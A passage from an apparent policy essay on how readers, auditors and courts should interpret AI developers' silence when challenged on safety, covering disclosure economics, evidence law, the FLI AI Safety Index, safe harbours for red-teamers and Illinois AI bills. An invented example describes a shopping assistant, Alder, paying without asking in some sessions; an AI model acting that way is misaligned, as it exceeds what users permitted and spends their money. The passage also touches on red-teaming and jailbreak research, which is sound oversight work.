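Some economists would say that these examples lead us to judge silent companies too leniently. In 1981 Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that under certain conditions buyers will assume a silent seller has the worst product on the market. The seller must know the product's quality and be able to prove it at no cost. It can stay silent but can't lie, and buyers must know all this.

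Suppose five developers each test their safeguards on 100 harmful requests. The safeguards block 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 of them. Readers know the five results but not which developer got which, and they assume that any developer that doesn't publish its result got the average of the unpublished results.

1. If nobody publishes, readers credit every developer with 60. The developers with 80 and 100 can do better by publishing, so they publish.
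2. The three remaining results average 40. The developer with 60 now does better by publishing.
3. The last two average 30, so the developer with 40 publishes as well.
4. Only the developer with 20 is left, and readers can work out its result.

Economists call this *unravelling*. Each developer publishes to avoid being mistaken for a worse one, and no law has to force it.

AI developers withhold more than this argument predicts. One reason, as Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), is that publishing can hurt the firm that does it, typically because rivals learn something useful. Suppose each developer loses the equivalent of 25 points by publishing. The developer with 100 still publishes, because it keeps 75 instead of 60. The other four then average 50, so the developer with 80 publishes and keeps 55. The remaining three average 40, but the developer with 60 would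 keep only 35 by publishing, so it stays silent. The unravelling stops there, and readers who assumed the worst about that developer would be badly wrong.

Ronald Dye identified another reason in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), which is that readers may not know whether a company has anything to disclose. Suppose five more developers have nothing to publish because they never ran the test, and that their safeguards would have blocked 60 requests on average. If the developers with 20 and 40 also keep quiet, the seven silent developers average about 51. Readers can't tell the two weak developers from those that never tested, so both gain by staying silent, while the developer with 60 still does better by publishing.

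Both problems are common in AI. Anthropic defended withholding METR's evidence about its research partly on the grounds that the evidence could help rivals, which is the kind of drawback to disclosure Verrecchia described. Outsiders also usually don't know which tests a developer has run, as in Dye's argument.

A good procedure can reduce both problems. If a developer has reason not to publish its evidence, it can show the evidence in confidence to a government body or another evaluator. The challenger can also ask "Have you tested this?" as a separate question to find out whether evidence exists. A developer that has tested and got a bad result must admit that it tested, refuse to answer an easy question, or lie. Lying is much riskier than silence, especially in California, where SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

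### Readers who are too trusting

Unravelling also requires readers to be suspicious enough. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to a receiver, but couldn't misstate it. The receiver then guessed the number. The receiver earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher one.

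Senders showed high numbers and hid low ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough about the hidden numbers. If everyone had reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom supposed, senders would have shown every number except perhaps 1, and receivers would have treated a hidden number as a 1.

A small amount of trust is enough to make hiding pay. Suppose senders hide every 1 and 2, so that the hidden numbers average 1.5, but receivers guess 2.5. A sender with a 2 then gains half a point by hiding it, and a sender with a 1 gains a point and a half. (The guess of 2.5 is an invented figure for illustration.)

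Jin and colleagues asked senders in their experiment what they expected receivers to do, and the senders' predictions were accurate on average. Senders withheld more when they expected receivers to be more trusting. If developers think the same way, they will disclose more once readers become harder to satisfy.

Receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback on their guesses. According to VoxEU's summary, policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence". People who read about AI safety are in a similar position to the receivers because they rarely learn what an unanswered challenge would have revealed. A public tracker that later recorded the result of an independent retest would help.

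However, the receivers in the game knew that the sender had a number and could show it for free. A reader who sees that a company ignored an email doesn't know whether the company has the evidence or could easily share it, so some trust is reasonable. The experiment supports judging silence more harshly mainly where a procedure has already made it easy to answer and established that the company has the evidence.

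### When courts let silence count

American courts are more cautious about drawing conclusions from silence than the unravelling argument would suggest. One of the leading cases began in a Rhode Island prison, where officers accused an inmate named Palmigiano of inciting a disturbance. The disciplinary board warned him that the state might prosecute him, that he could stay silent, and that the board would hold his silence against him. He had received the charge and the main evidence the day before. He said nothing, and the board put him in segregation for 30 days.

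In *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court's majority upheld the punishment of a prisoner who had stayed silent before a disciplinary board. It noted that his silence alone could not have supported a guilty finding, because the prison's rules required substantial evidence, and that the board also had officers' reports. The majority said its decision was consistent with the prevailing rule in civil lawsuits, under which the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination does not stop a court from drawing an adverse inference when a party refuses to testify in response to probative evidence.

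Justice William Brennan, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissented from this part of the ruling. He argued that the state may not penalise silence in such a hearing at all, and that the privilege also protects innocent people who fear that an answer would connect them with a crime they did not commit. His second argument concerns accuracy as well as rights, because silence is weaker evidence when innocent people have good reasons for it.

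Criminal trials follow the opposite rule. In *Griffin v. California* (1965), the Supreme Court barred judges and prosecutors from suggesting to a jury that a defendant's failure to testify is evidence of guilt. *The Extraordinary Trajectory of Griffin* (2017) quotes the Court's reasoning that such an inference "cuts down on the privilege by making its assertion costly". The Court was protecting the right against self-incrimination and did not find that silence is worthless as evidence. In *Adverse Inferences from Silence* (1989), the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Policy criticized such restrictions for hiding relevant evidence from juries and making defendants less likely to testify.

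AI developers have a much weaker claim than criminal defendants to protection from having their silence held against them. American companies have no Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination, and losing a reader's trust is far less serious than going to prison. But readers shouldn't treat the silence of an employee who faces prosecution as evidence about the company's model.

A court can sometimes treat a person's silence outside the witness box as an *adopted admission*. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, the other side can use an accusation as evidence against a person whose conduct shows that they accept it. For silence to qualify, courts generally require that the person heard and understood the accusation, knew whether it was true, was free to reply, and would naturally have denied it if it were false.

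An unanswered letter often fails that test. In *A. B. Leach & Co. v. Peirson* (1927), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a person can no more impose a duty to answer a charge by letter than impose a duty to pay by sending goods. Uninvited critics of AI companies should keep this in mind. (A formal request for admission in a lawsuit, which comes with its own deadline, is an exception.)

Silence also proves little if it has another obvious explanation. In *United States v. Hale* (1975), police had asked a robbery suspect about money they found on him, and he did not answer. When he explained the money at his trial, the prosecutor used his earlier silence to suggest that he had made the explanation up. The U.S. Supreme Court found that he could just as easily have been relying on his right to remain silent, which puts the likelihood ratio close to 1.

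A developer may also be unable to answer because it no longer has the records. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic records that a party should have kept for a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to keep, and can't replace. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair it. But the judge or jury may presume that the records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party meant to deprive the other side of them. The rule has taken this form since 2015, and its drafters reasoned that records lost through carelessness might have helped either side.

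Suppose a developer routinely deletes chat logs after 30 days, and a challenge about a failure arrives on day 40. The missing logs are no evidence that the challenge is right. If the challenge arrives on day 10 and nobody remembers to stop the deletion, the developer has been careless, but the logs could still have shown that the challenge was wrong. If an employee deletes them on day 11 because of what they contain, readers can reasonably infer that they supported the challenge.

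The conditions in these rules translate well to AI. Silence should count as evidence of a flaw only if:

1. the developer received the challenge and could understand it;
2. it knew the answer or had the evidence to find out;
3. a developer in its position would normally have denied a false claim;
4. it had no other good reason to keep quiet;
5. something besides the silence supports the challenge;
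6. if it lost the evidence, it did so on purpose after it should have known to keep it.

Most of these conditions make it less likely that a developer with a good answer would stay silent. The requirement for other evidence instead raises the probability, before counting the silence, that the developer has no good answer.

### Grading companies that don't answer

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, grades AI developers about twice a year. It collects public evidence, surveys each company, and gives the results to a panel of outside experts. Its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Seven reviewers graded the areas they knew best, and each company's overall score is the average of its six area scores.

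The survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) asks about matters that companies rarely publish, such as protections for whistleblowers, outside testing before release, and the use of new models inside the company. Companies had from 28 May to 17 June to respond for the summer edition, and from 13 to 31 October for the winter edition, which the institute published that December.

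| Edition | Answered | Did not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta |
| Winter 2025 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Meta |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI |

The institute encourages companies to answer its survey partly by naming those that don't. In December 2025 its president, Max Tegmark, told Fortune (2025) that Meta was the only American company that hadn't answered. Meta answered the next survey, though it's impossible to say whether the publicity was the reason. By then xAI had stopped answering, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) named it along with the other three.

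A company that doesn't answer can lose marks directly, because answering is one of ten indicators in the information-sharing area. Another is whether the company has endorsed the institute's own statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe and the public supports it. An obvious objection is that the Index therefore grades cooperation with the institute instead of safety.

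Answering the survey has a small direct effect on a company's score. If reviewers weighted everything equally, it would account for one-sixtieth of the overall score, and going from an F to an A on that indicator would add about 0.07 points on a scale that runs to 4.3. That could still matter when scores are close. xAI scored 0.65 in 2026, just below the 0.7 that corresponds to a D-, and Z.ai, which answered, finished only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't. But reviewers choose their own weights, so outsiders can't calculate the actual effect.

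The indirect effect may be larger, because the answers provide evidence for other indicators. In 2026, each of the five companies that answered scored higher than any of the four that didn't, with averages of 1.83 and 0.58. Reviewers may have rewarded companies for supplying evidence. Companies with better practices may also have had more reason to answer, as the unravelling argument implies.

The summer 2025 results had no such pattern. Anthropic came first without answering, and OpenAI came second after answering. Companies that didn't answer alternated with companies that did, down to DeepSeek, which came seventh without answering. Anthropic could do well without answering because it had already published so much. Zhipu AI answered and received a failing grade.

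Answering can also expose a company to criticism. OpenAI told the institute in 2026 that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. It also disclosed that some outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use, which the institute cited as a weakness. The four companies that stayed silent avoided such admissions, so it would be unfair to OpenAI if they faced no penalty for their silence.

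The objection is strongest where reviewers had little evidence. The institute acknowledges that it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice and can't verify what companies tell it. It gave Alibaba Cloud an F for risk assessment, where it found almost nothing to assess, but a C- for current harms. That area includes standard safety tests that anyone can run on the company's models, and its test results were better than reviewers had expected. The F is good evidence that Alibaba Cloud publishes little about its risk assessments, but much weaker evidence that its models are dangerous.

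The institute said in 2025 that its methods might also disadvantage Chinese companies, because they reward voluntary disclosure, which is less common in Chinese corporate culture. It has since given reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules. DeepSeek has not answered any of the three surveys, so readers learn little from its latest silence. xAI's silence is more informative because the company had answered before, though staff turnover or its reorganisation as SpaceXAI could also explain the change.

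The Index is a reasonable guide to how far companies let outsiders check their safety work. It would be a better guide to safety if the institute published a separate score based only on evidence it can gather without a company's help. In December 2025, the Foundation Model Transparency Index relied on such evidence for the six of its 13 companies that didn't take part, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

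### A checklist for reading silence

Anyone judging an unanswered challenge should decide separately whether the flaw exists and whether the company can be held to account. A journalist might write, "The company did not answer a notice sent on 1 May by the deadline of 12 June," and then say how strong the evidence for the flaw is.

| Question | Evidence about the flaw | Evidence about the company's accountability |
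|---|---|---|
| Did the challenge reach someone able to act on it? | If not, silence counts for nothing | If not, the company may lack a working channel, which counts against it |
| Was the challenge specific, with evidence to check? | This sets the starting probability, often the most important number | Ignoring a vague complaint is a minor failing, and ignoring a specific one is serious |
| Did the company have a deadline and know that its silence would become public? | If so, silence counts for more | Missing the deadline counts against the company even if the challenge is wrong |
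| Could it have disputed the claim without revealing anything sensitive? | If so, silence counts for much more | It should have taken a position, even without giving its evidence |
| Does it have the relevant logs or test results? | If not, silence counts for little | Failing to run an important test is a fault of its own |
| Is there another good reason for silence, such as a lawsuit or a risk of helping attackers? | If so, silence counts for less | The company should state the reason and offer the evidence to a confidential reader |
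| Does it usually answer challenges like this one? | An unusual silence counts for more, and a habitual one for almost nothing | A habit of silence is worse than a single lapse |
| Did it lose or delete records after the challenge arrived? | Deliberate deletion is strong evidence, and an accident is weak evidence | Both count against the company |
| Has anyone independent repeated the test? | A good retest outweighs any silence | A passed retest doesn't excuse the failure to answer |

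## Waivers, missed deadlines and legal protection

When a developer misses the deadline for disputing a finding, people often say that it has "waived" its objection. They use the same word when someone excuses a developer from answering, and when a developer promises not to sue the researcher who found the flaw. These need separate rules because a missed deadline may be an accident, an excuse should require someone else's permission, and a promise not to sue is a choice the developer makes in advance.

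### Losing an objection by raising it too late

A party that fails to assert a right in time may lose it, which lawyers call *forfeiture*. In *United States v. Olano* (1993), the US Supreme Court distinguished forfeiture from waiver in the strict sense, which means deliberately giving up a known right.

American civil courts apply forfeiture quite harshly. A plaintiff in federal court lists their allegations in a complaint, and the defendant usually has 21 days to answer. Under Justia's *Rule 8*, the defendant admits every allegation it doesn't deny, except those about the amount of damages. It can admit part of an allegation and deny the rest. If it doesn't know whether an allegation is true, it can say so, which counts as a denial.

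Later in the case, either side can send the other a list of statements to admit or deny. These may concern facts, opinions about facts, how the law applies to them, or whether a document is genuine, according to Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*. The recipient normally has 30 days to respond, and any statement it leaves unanswered counts as admitted. Here it can plead ignorance only after a reasonable inquiry. The District of Columbia's local courts have a very similar rule. D.C. Courts' *Rule 36. Requests for Admission* describes an admitted matter as "conclusively established" unless the court allows the party to withdraw the admission, so the other side no longer has to prove it.

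If a lawyer forgets a deadline, the defendant can therefore lose a point it would easily have won. Courts accept this because they can't hold a trial on every point that nobody disputes. The D.C. rule also limits the damage, because nobody can use the admission against the same party in another proceeding.

An auditor also has to finish at some point, and could adopt much the same rule. In the earlier example of 100 challenges, developers ignored 18 after formal notice, and 8 of those 18 were wrong. The auditor should list all 18 as "uncontested", because listing them as confirmed would mean publishing eight false statements. For its own audit, it can then treat the findings as accepted, stop gathering evidence on them and expect the developer to make repairs. Another auditor, a customer or a court shouldn't take the label as proof that a finding is correct.

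A developer that doesn't reply to a finding should lose its right to object only if the auditor already had evidence for the finding and had told a named person at the company what would happen if nobody replied. A developer that answers 12 of 15 findings should lose its objections to only the other three. If it replies that it doesn't know, it should have to say what it checked and when it will know more, because it has the logs.

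D.C. judges may let a party withdraw an admission if that would help them decide the case on its merits, and if they aren't persuaded that it would prejudice the other side. An auditor should give more weight to the merits, since people who had no part in the dispute rely on its report. It should reopen a finding when the developer:

1. supplies evidence that could change the finding, such as logs or a rerun of the test;
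2. explains why it didn't supply the evidence in time;
3. accepts that the report stays public in the meantime, with a note that the finding is under review.

An auditor should accept good evidence after a deadline even if the developer explains the delay poorly, though it could charge the developer for the extra work. If METR had been wrong about the miscounted survey response and Anthropic had found the missing answer a month after the deadline, METR should have corrected the number as soon as it saw the answer. Anthropic's only loss would have been that the original report didn't include its response.

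An auditor should also correct obvious mistakes that the developer never noticed. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party can normally challenge a decision to admit evidence only if it objected at the time and gave a specific reason. But a court may correct a plain error that affects a substantial right even without such an objection.

### Excusing a developer from answering

A developer sometimes has a good reason to withhold or delay an answer. The exception should usually apply only to the public answer, or part of it. The developer still has to acknowledge the report and fix whatever is wrong.

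| Ground | What the developer must show | Who grants the excuse | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | The number and status of the earlier report | The developer, subject to spot checks | When the earlier report gets an answer, which goes to both reporters |
| Insufficient detail | Exactly what is missing | The developer, subject to spot checks | When the reporter supplies it |
| Unfixed flaw | That the flaw still works, and a date for the repair | An outside coordinator | On repair, or after 90 days |
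| Security | Which part of the answer would help an attacker | A government institute or an auditor that has read the full answer | At a yearly review, unless the danger remains |
| Live litigation | The case, and which facts overlap | The auditor | When the case ends, or after six months unless renewed |

Developers can screen out duplicate and vague reports themselves, but an outside body should decide whether the other grounds for a waiver apply, because a company would gain too much by excusing itself. CERT/CC could handle many of the cases involving unfixed flaws, since it already coordinates embargoes. The auditors that signatories of the White House accord have promised to hire could handle the rest, if their contracts allow it.

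Litigation is probably the easiest ground to abuse, because a large developer is nearly always in court over something. A developer that cites it should have to identify a filed case, or a written threat of one, about the same facts. The excuse is also much weaker once the developer has answered the complaint, because it has already had to admit or deny the same allegations, usually in a public document.

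While a developer is excused from answering a challenge, it should stop repeating the challenged claim or say that it is under challenge. Otherwise customers would keep relying on a claim that the company doesn't have to defend. The developer should still write the full answer and keep it. Similarly, under the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a developer that redacts a required document must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the removed information for five years.

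Suppose a university lab tests Alder, an invented shopping assistant whose developer publicly claims that it always asks before paying. In 7 of 200 sessions, Alder pays without asking. The lab reports this on 2 March, so a public answer is due 30 business days later, on 13 April. The developer tells the lab that it has reproduced the problem, then asks to say nothing publicly until it has a fix, because thieves could exploit the flaw.

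The coordinator agrees only in part. It lets the developer keep the details secret for up to 90 days from the report, but requires a public entry and the withdrawal of the claim. By late May the entry reads:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Report | No. 27, received 2 March from a university lab |
| Product | Alder 3.2 |
| Claim challenged | "Alder always asks before it pays" |
| Developer's position | Accepted, with a private answer to the lab on 23 March |
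| Excuse | Unfixed flaw, granted by the coordinator on 30 March |
| What the excuse covers | The cause of the failure and how to trigger it |
| Status of the claim | Withdrawn on 1 April |
| Latest end date | 31 May |
| How the excuse ended | Repair released on 4 May, public answer on 15 May |
| Retest | No failures in 400 sessions, by the lab, 22 May |

If the developer had not finished the repair by 31 May, the excuse would have ended anyway, and the developer would have had to publish everything except the exact trigger. The retest found no failures, but Alder could still be failing in up to about 0.7% of sessions, so the developer would be unwise to put the word "always" back.

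### Promising not to sue researchers

In March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, asked AI companies to promise researchers a legal safe harbour from lawsuits and a technical safe harbour from account suspensions. Co-author Reid Southen, a film artist, had lost his Midjourney account after showing that the image generator could reproduce scenes from films.

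One worry is that anyone whose account is suspended could claim to be a researcher. The paper suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, or that companies could offer a proper appeal. More than 300 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

Since May 2022, the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. It also concerns security flaws, so a researcher who tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice can't be sure that it applies.

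Researchers then asked for an exemption from section 1201 of US copyright law, which forbids bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years, and one already covered security research. In October 2024 the Librarian refused to add one for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Register of Copyrights, who advises on these requests, had concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms. That is a fairly good argument for the technical safe harbour, since a copyright exemption can't restore a suspended account.

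Developers' promises of legal protection have grown, but unevenly. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise not to sue people who follow their rules for security research. However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to get harmful answers from a model breaks developers' usage policies. They add that the promises may not cover jailbreaks, because security programmes often exclude them. Johnson notes that the safe harbour in the 2025 paper on flaw reporting would also cover safety research.

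The EU code of practice has the strongest wording. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise independent evaluators no "legal or technical retaliation", which covers both halves of the 2024 proposal. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately:

- disrupt the model's service without permission;
- misuse confidential user data;
- use their access to endanger the public;
- use their findings as a threat.

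They must also follow the developer's published disclosure procedure. These conditions are reasonable, and most careful researchers would meet them without trying. But the promise protects evaluators the developer has given access under the code, and someone with only an ordinary account can't safely assume that it applies to them. Some companies haven't made the promise at all. Meta, for example, declined to sign the code in July 2025.

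Before testing begins, a developer that wants outsiders to report problems should publish a promise not to sue them or suspend their accounts for their research. The promise should cover jailbreaks and other safety flaws and require no confidentiality agreement. The developer also shouldn't be able to withdraw it from someone who has already relied on it. A developer can give up only its own claims, so a user whose data a researcher exposed could still sue, and a prosecutor could still bring charges.

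Developers can also retaliate without suing. They can stop inviting an evaluator or end the evaluator's free credits, and say that their priorities have changed. One such decision is weak evidence of retaliation. A sensible rule would require developers to give a written reason whenever they cut existing access within a year of a critical finding, and would let the evaluator publish that reason.

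### What a candid reply exposes in court

Developers also have legal worries. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of lawsuits could deter developers from documenting their models' risks, because the record might help a plaintiff prove negligence. The fear has some basis, since US courts normally allow a company's own statements to be used against it, and the exceptions cover only part of a good reply.

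**Later repairs.** Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, if someone takes measures after an injury that would have made it less likely, nobody may use those measures to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect, or the need for a warning. Without this rule, a company might not fix a dangerous product for fear that the fix would look like an admission of fault. A court may still admit evidence of the measures for another purpose, such as contradicting a witness or, if the company disputes it, showing that a precaution was feasible.

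The rule protects repairs made after the injury in question, but several federal appeals courts have held that it doesn't cover a company's investigation of what went wrong. These limits matter in the earlier reply about Larch, the invented chatbot that sometimes left out a crisis helpline. The company learned of the fault on 3 March and changed the software on 20 March.

| What the company wrote | In a lawsuit over harm on 10 March | In a lawsuit over harm on 10 April |
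|---|---|---|
| It moved the helpline to the top on 20 March | Kept out as proof of fault | Not protected |
| The app had been cutting off long answers | Probably not protected | Probably not protected |
| Larch still fails 6 times in 400, for unknown reasons | Probably not protected, but less relevant | Not protected, and the most damaging line |

Rule 407 does not protect most of the sentences that made the reply useful to the charity. State courts have their own versions of the rule. In California, where several of the largest developers are based, courts allow evidence of later repairs in strict product liability cases, which don't require the plaintiff to prove negligence.

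**Settlement talks.** Rule 408 covers offers to settle a disputed claim and statements made while negotiating over it. According to Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, neither side may use these to prove or disprove the claim or its amount, or to show that the other has contradicted itself. The rule would rarely protect a developer's reply to a researcher who reports a flaw, because the researcher usually isn't demanding compensation and has no claim to settle. Writing "without prejudice" at the top of the reply doesn't make it a settlement offer.

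**Privilege.** Conversations with a lawyer to get legal advice are privileged, and documents prepared for a lawsuit have some protection, but the underlying facts have none. A company can refuse to disclose what it told its lawyer about the 21 omissions, but telling the lawyer doesn't let it hide the omissions themselves.

Some companies try to extend privilege by having lawyers commission every investigation, but this can fail. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. The bank's lawyers had arranged the report, but the court reasoned that the bank would have needed a similar one for business reasons anyway.

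This tactic could do more damage in AI when it works. Anthropic's October agreement with METR keeps legally privileged information off limits, so a developer with similar terms could withhold a safety investigation from its evaluator by running it through the legal department. Privilege also discourages companies from sharing documents confidentially with the government, because most federal appeals courts have held that a company that shows privileged documents to a government agency can't then withhold them from people who sue it.

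But silence is risky for the company too. The charity's report would show that the company knew of the failures from 3 March, and a jury would want to know what it did next. The company could defend itself much better if it had promptly investigated and fixed the failures than if it had left the email unread.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that admitting a fault need not bring more legal claims. In 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) found that new claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 a month for every 100,000 patient visits. The study had no control group, and claims may have been falling elsewhere in Michigan too. The hospitals also paid compensation, which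 an AI developer does not do when replying to a red-teamer.

### The Illinois liability shield

A legislature could reduce developers' fear of lawsuits by limiting what people can sue them for. Illinois considered this in 2026 with SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham filed in February. The bill concerned disasters in which a model caused or materially enabled at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The disaster also had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

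The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would shield a developer from liability for such a disaster if the developer hadn't caused it "intentionally or recklessly" and had met two conditions. The developer would have to publish a safety protocol and follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release. It could redact both documents to protect trade secrets. It could skip both conditions if it didn't reasonably foresee a material difference, in abilities or in risk of causing such harm, between the model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

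OpenAI backed the bill, and Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Munis (2026) asked two law professors about the bill in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that a company's state of mind typically doesn't matter when a highly dangerous activity causes harm, and that intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible", because it would give developers near-total protection in return for very little.

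The best argument for a shield like this is that developers who fear lawsuits less would investigate more and write more down. SB 3444 would probably have had a weaker effect, and perhaps the opposite one. A developer could have qualified without responding to outside findings. Its protocol had to describe whether and how it would use third parties, so stating that it would not use them would apparently have been enough. The developer also had to follow its protocol only until release, and most outside researchers can't begin testing until after that.

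The recklessness standard makes this worse. Recklessness generally means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. A developer that read a report of a dangerous flaw and did nothing might lose its legal protection, while one that never opened its safety inbox might look merely careless and keep it. A court could treat deliberately not looking as reckless, but a plaintiff would have to prove that it was deliberate. Under an ordinary negligence rule, the company is also responsible for what it should have known, so ignoring the inbox helps it much less.

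In May, OpenAI said that it did not support the liability shield. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes written testimony from the company's Caitlin Niedermeyer, who said OpenAI had backed the bill to help align state rules with emerging national standards. She wrote that the company had been "silent" on the shield, which some people took as an endorsement.

OpenAI's earlier statement, in CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*, fits that account because it praised shared safety rules and didn't mention the shield. But it is hard to support the rest of SB 3444 while taking no position on the shield. The bill made publishing a safety protocol a condition of getting the shield and didn't otherwise require it, so without the shield there was almost nothing left to support. OpenAI had testified for the bill and could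 easily have objected to the shield, so people had good reason to read its silence as agreement. It was also right to let OpenAI correct the record later.

The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May, the day the bill's last deadline expired, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). By then both companies supported a stricter bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

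Illinois's SB 315 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. California and New York have no such requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

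The Senate's May amendment to SB 315 also included a much milder protection for candour, exempting incident reports, unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from public records requests. A journalist or competitor couldn't get these documents just by asking the state, but the exemption did not take away an injured person's right to sue.

### A narrower protection for replies

Air accident investigations offer a better model than SB 3444. Federal law bars people from using any part of a National Transportation Safety Board accident report, including the board's conclusions, in a lawsuit for damages. But the board lets them use its investigators' factual reports, so victims can still prove what happened.

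A similar rule for AI could protect a developer's reply to an outside finding on these terms:

1. The reply is on time and answers the specific finding.
2. Nobody may use the reply itself to prove negligence or a defect in a lawsuit for damages.
3. Plaintiffs may still use the original finding, the date the developer received it, and the developer's logs and test results.
4. The developer loses the protection if the reply is knowingly false or misleading, or if it fails without good reason to make a repair it promised.
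5. Regulators may use the reply for any purpose.

Protecting replies would put injured people at a fairly small disadvantage, since they would have to assemble facts that the reply would have given them in one place. The benefit is less certain. Many American states bar patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence, and *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) found that such laws did not generally reduce malpractice claims. Protecting replies might not reduce claims against AI developers either, but it would give their engineers an argument for replying when the legal department tells them to write nothing.

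In the Larch case, the family of someone harmed on 10 April could still show the jury the charity's transcripts, the date they arrived and the results of the company's 400 new tests. The family couldn't quote the company's admission that it didn't know why Larch was still failing, but they could question its engineers about that under oath.
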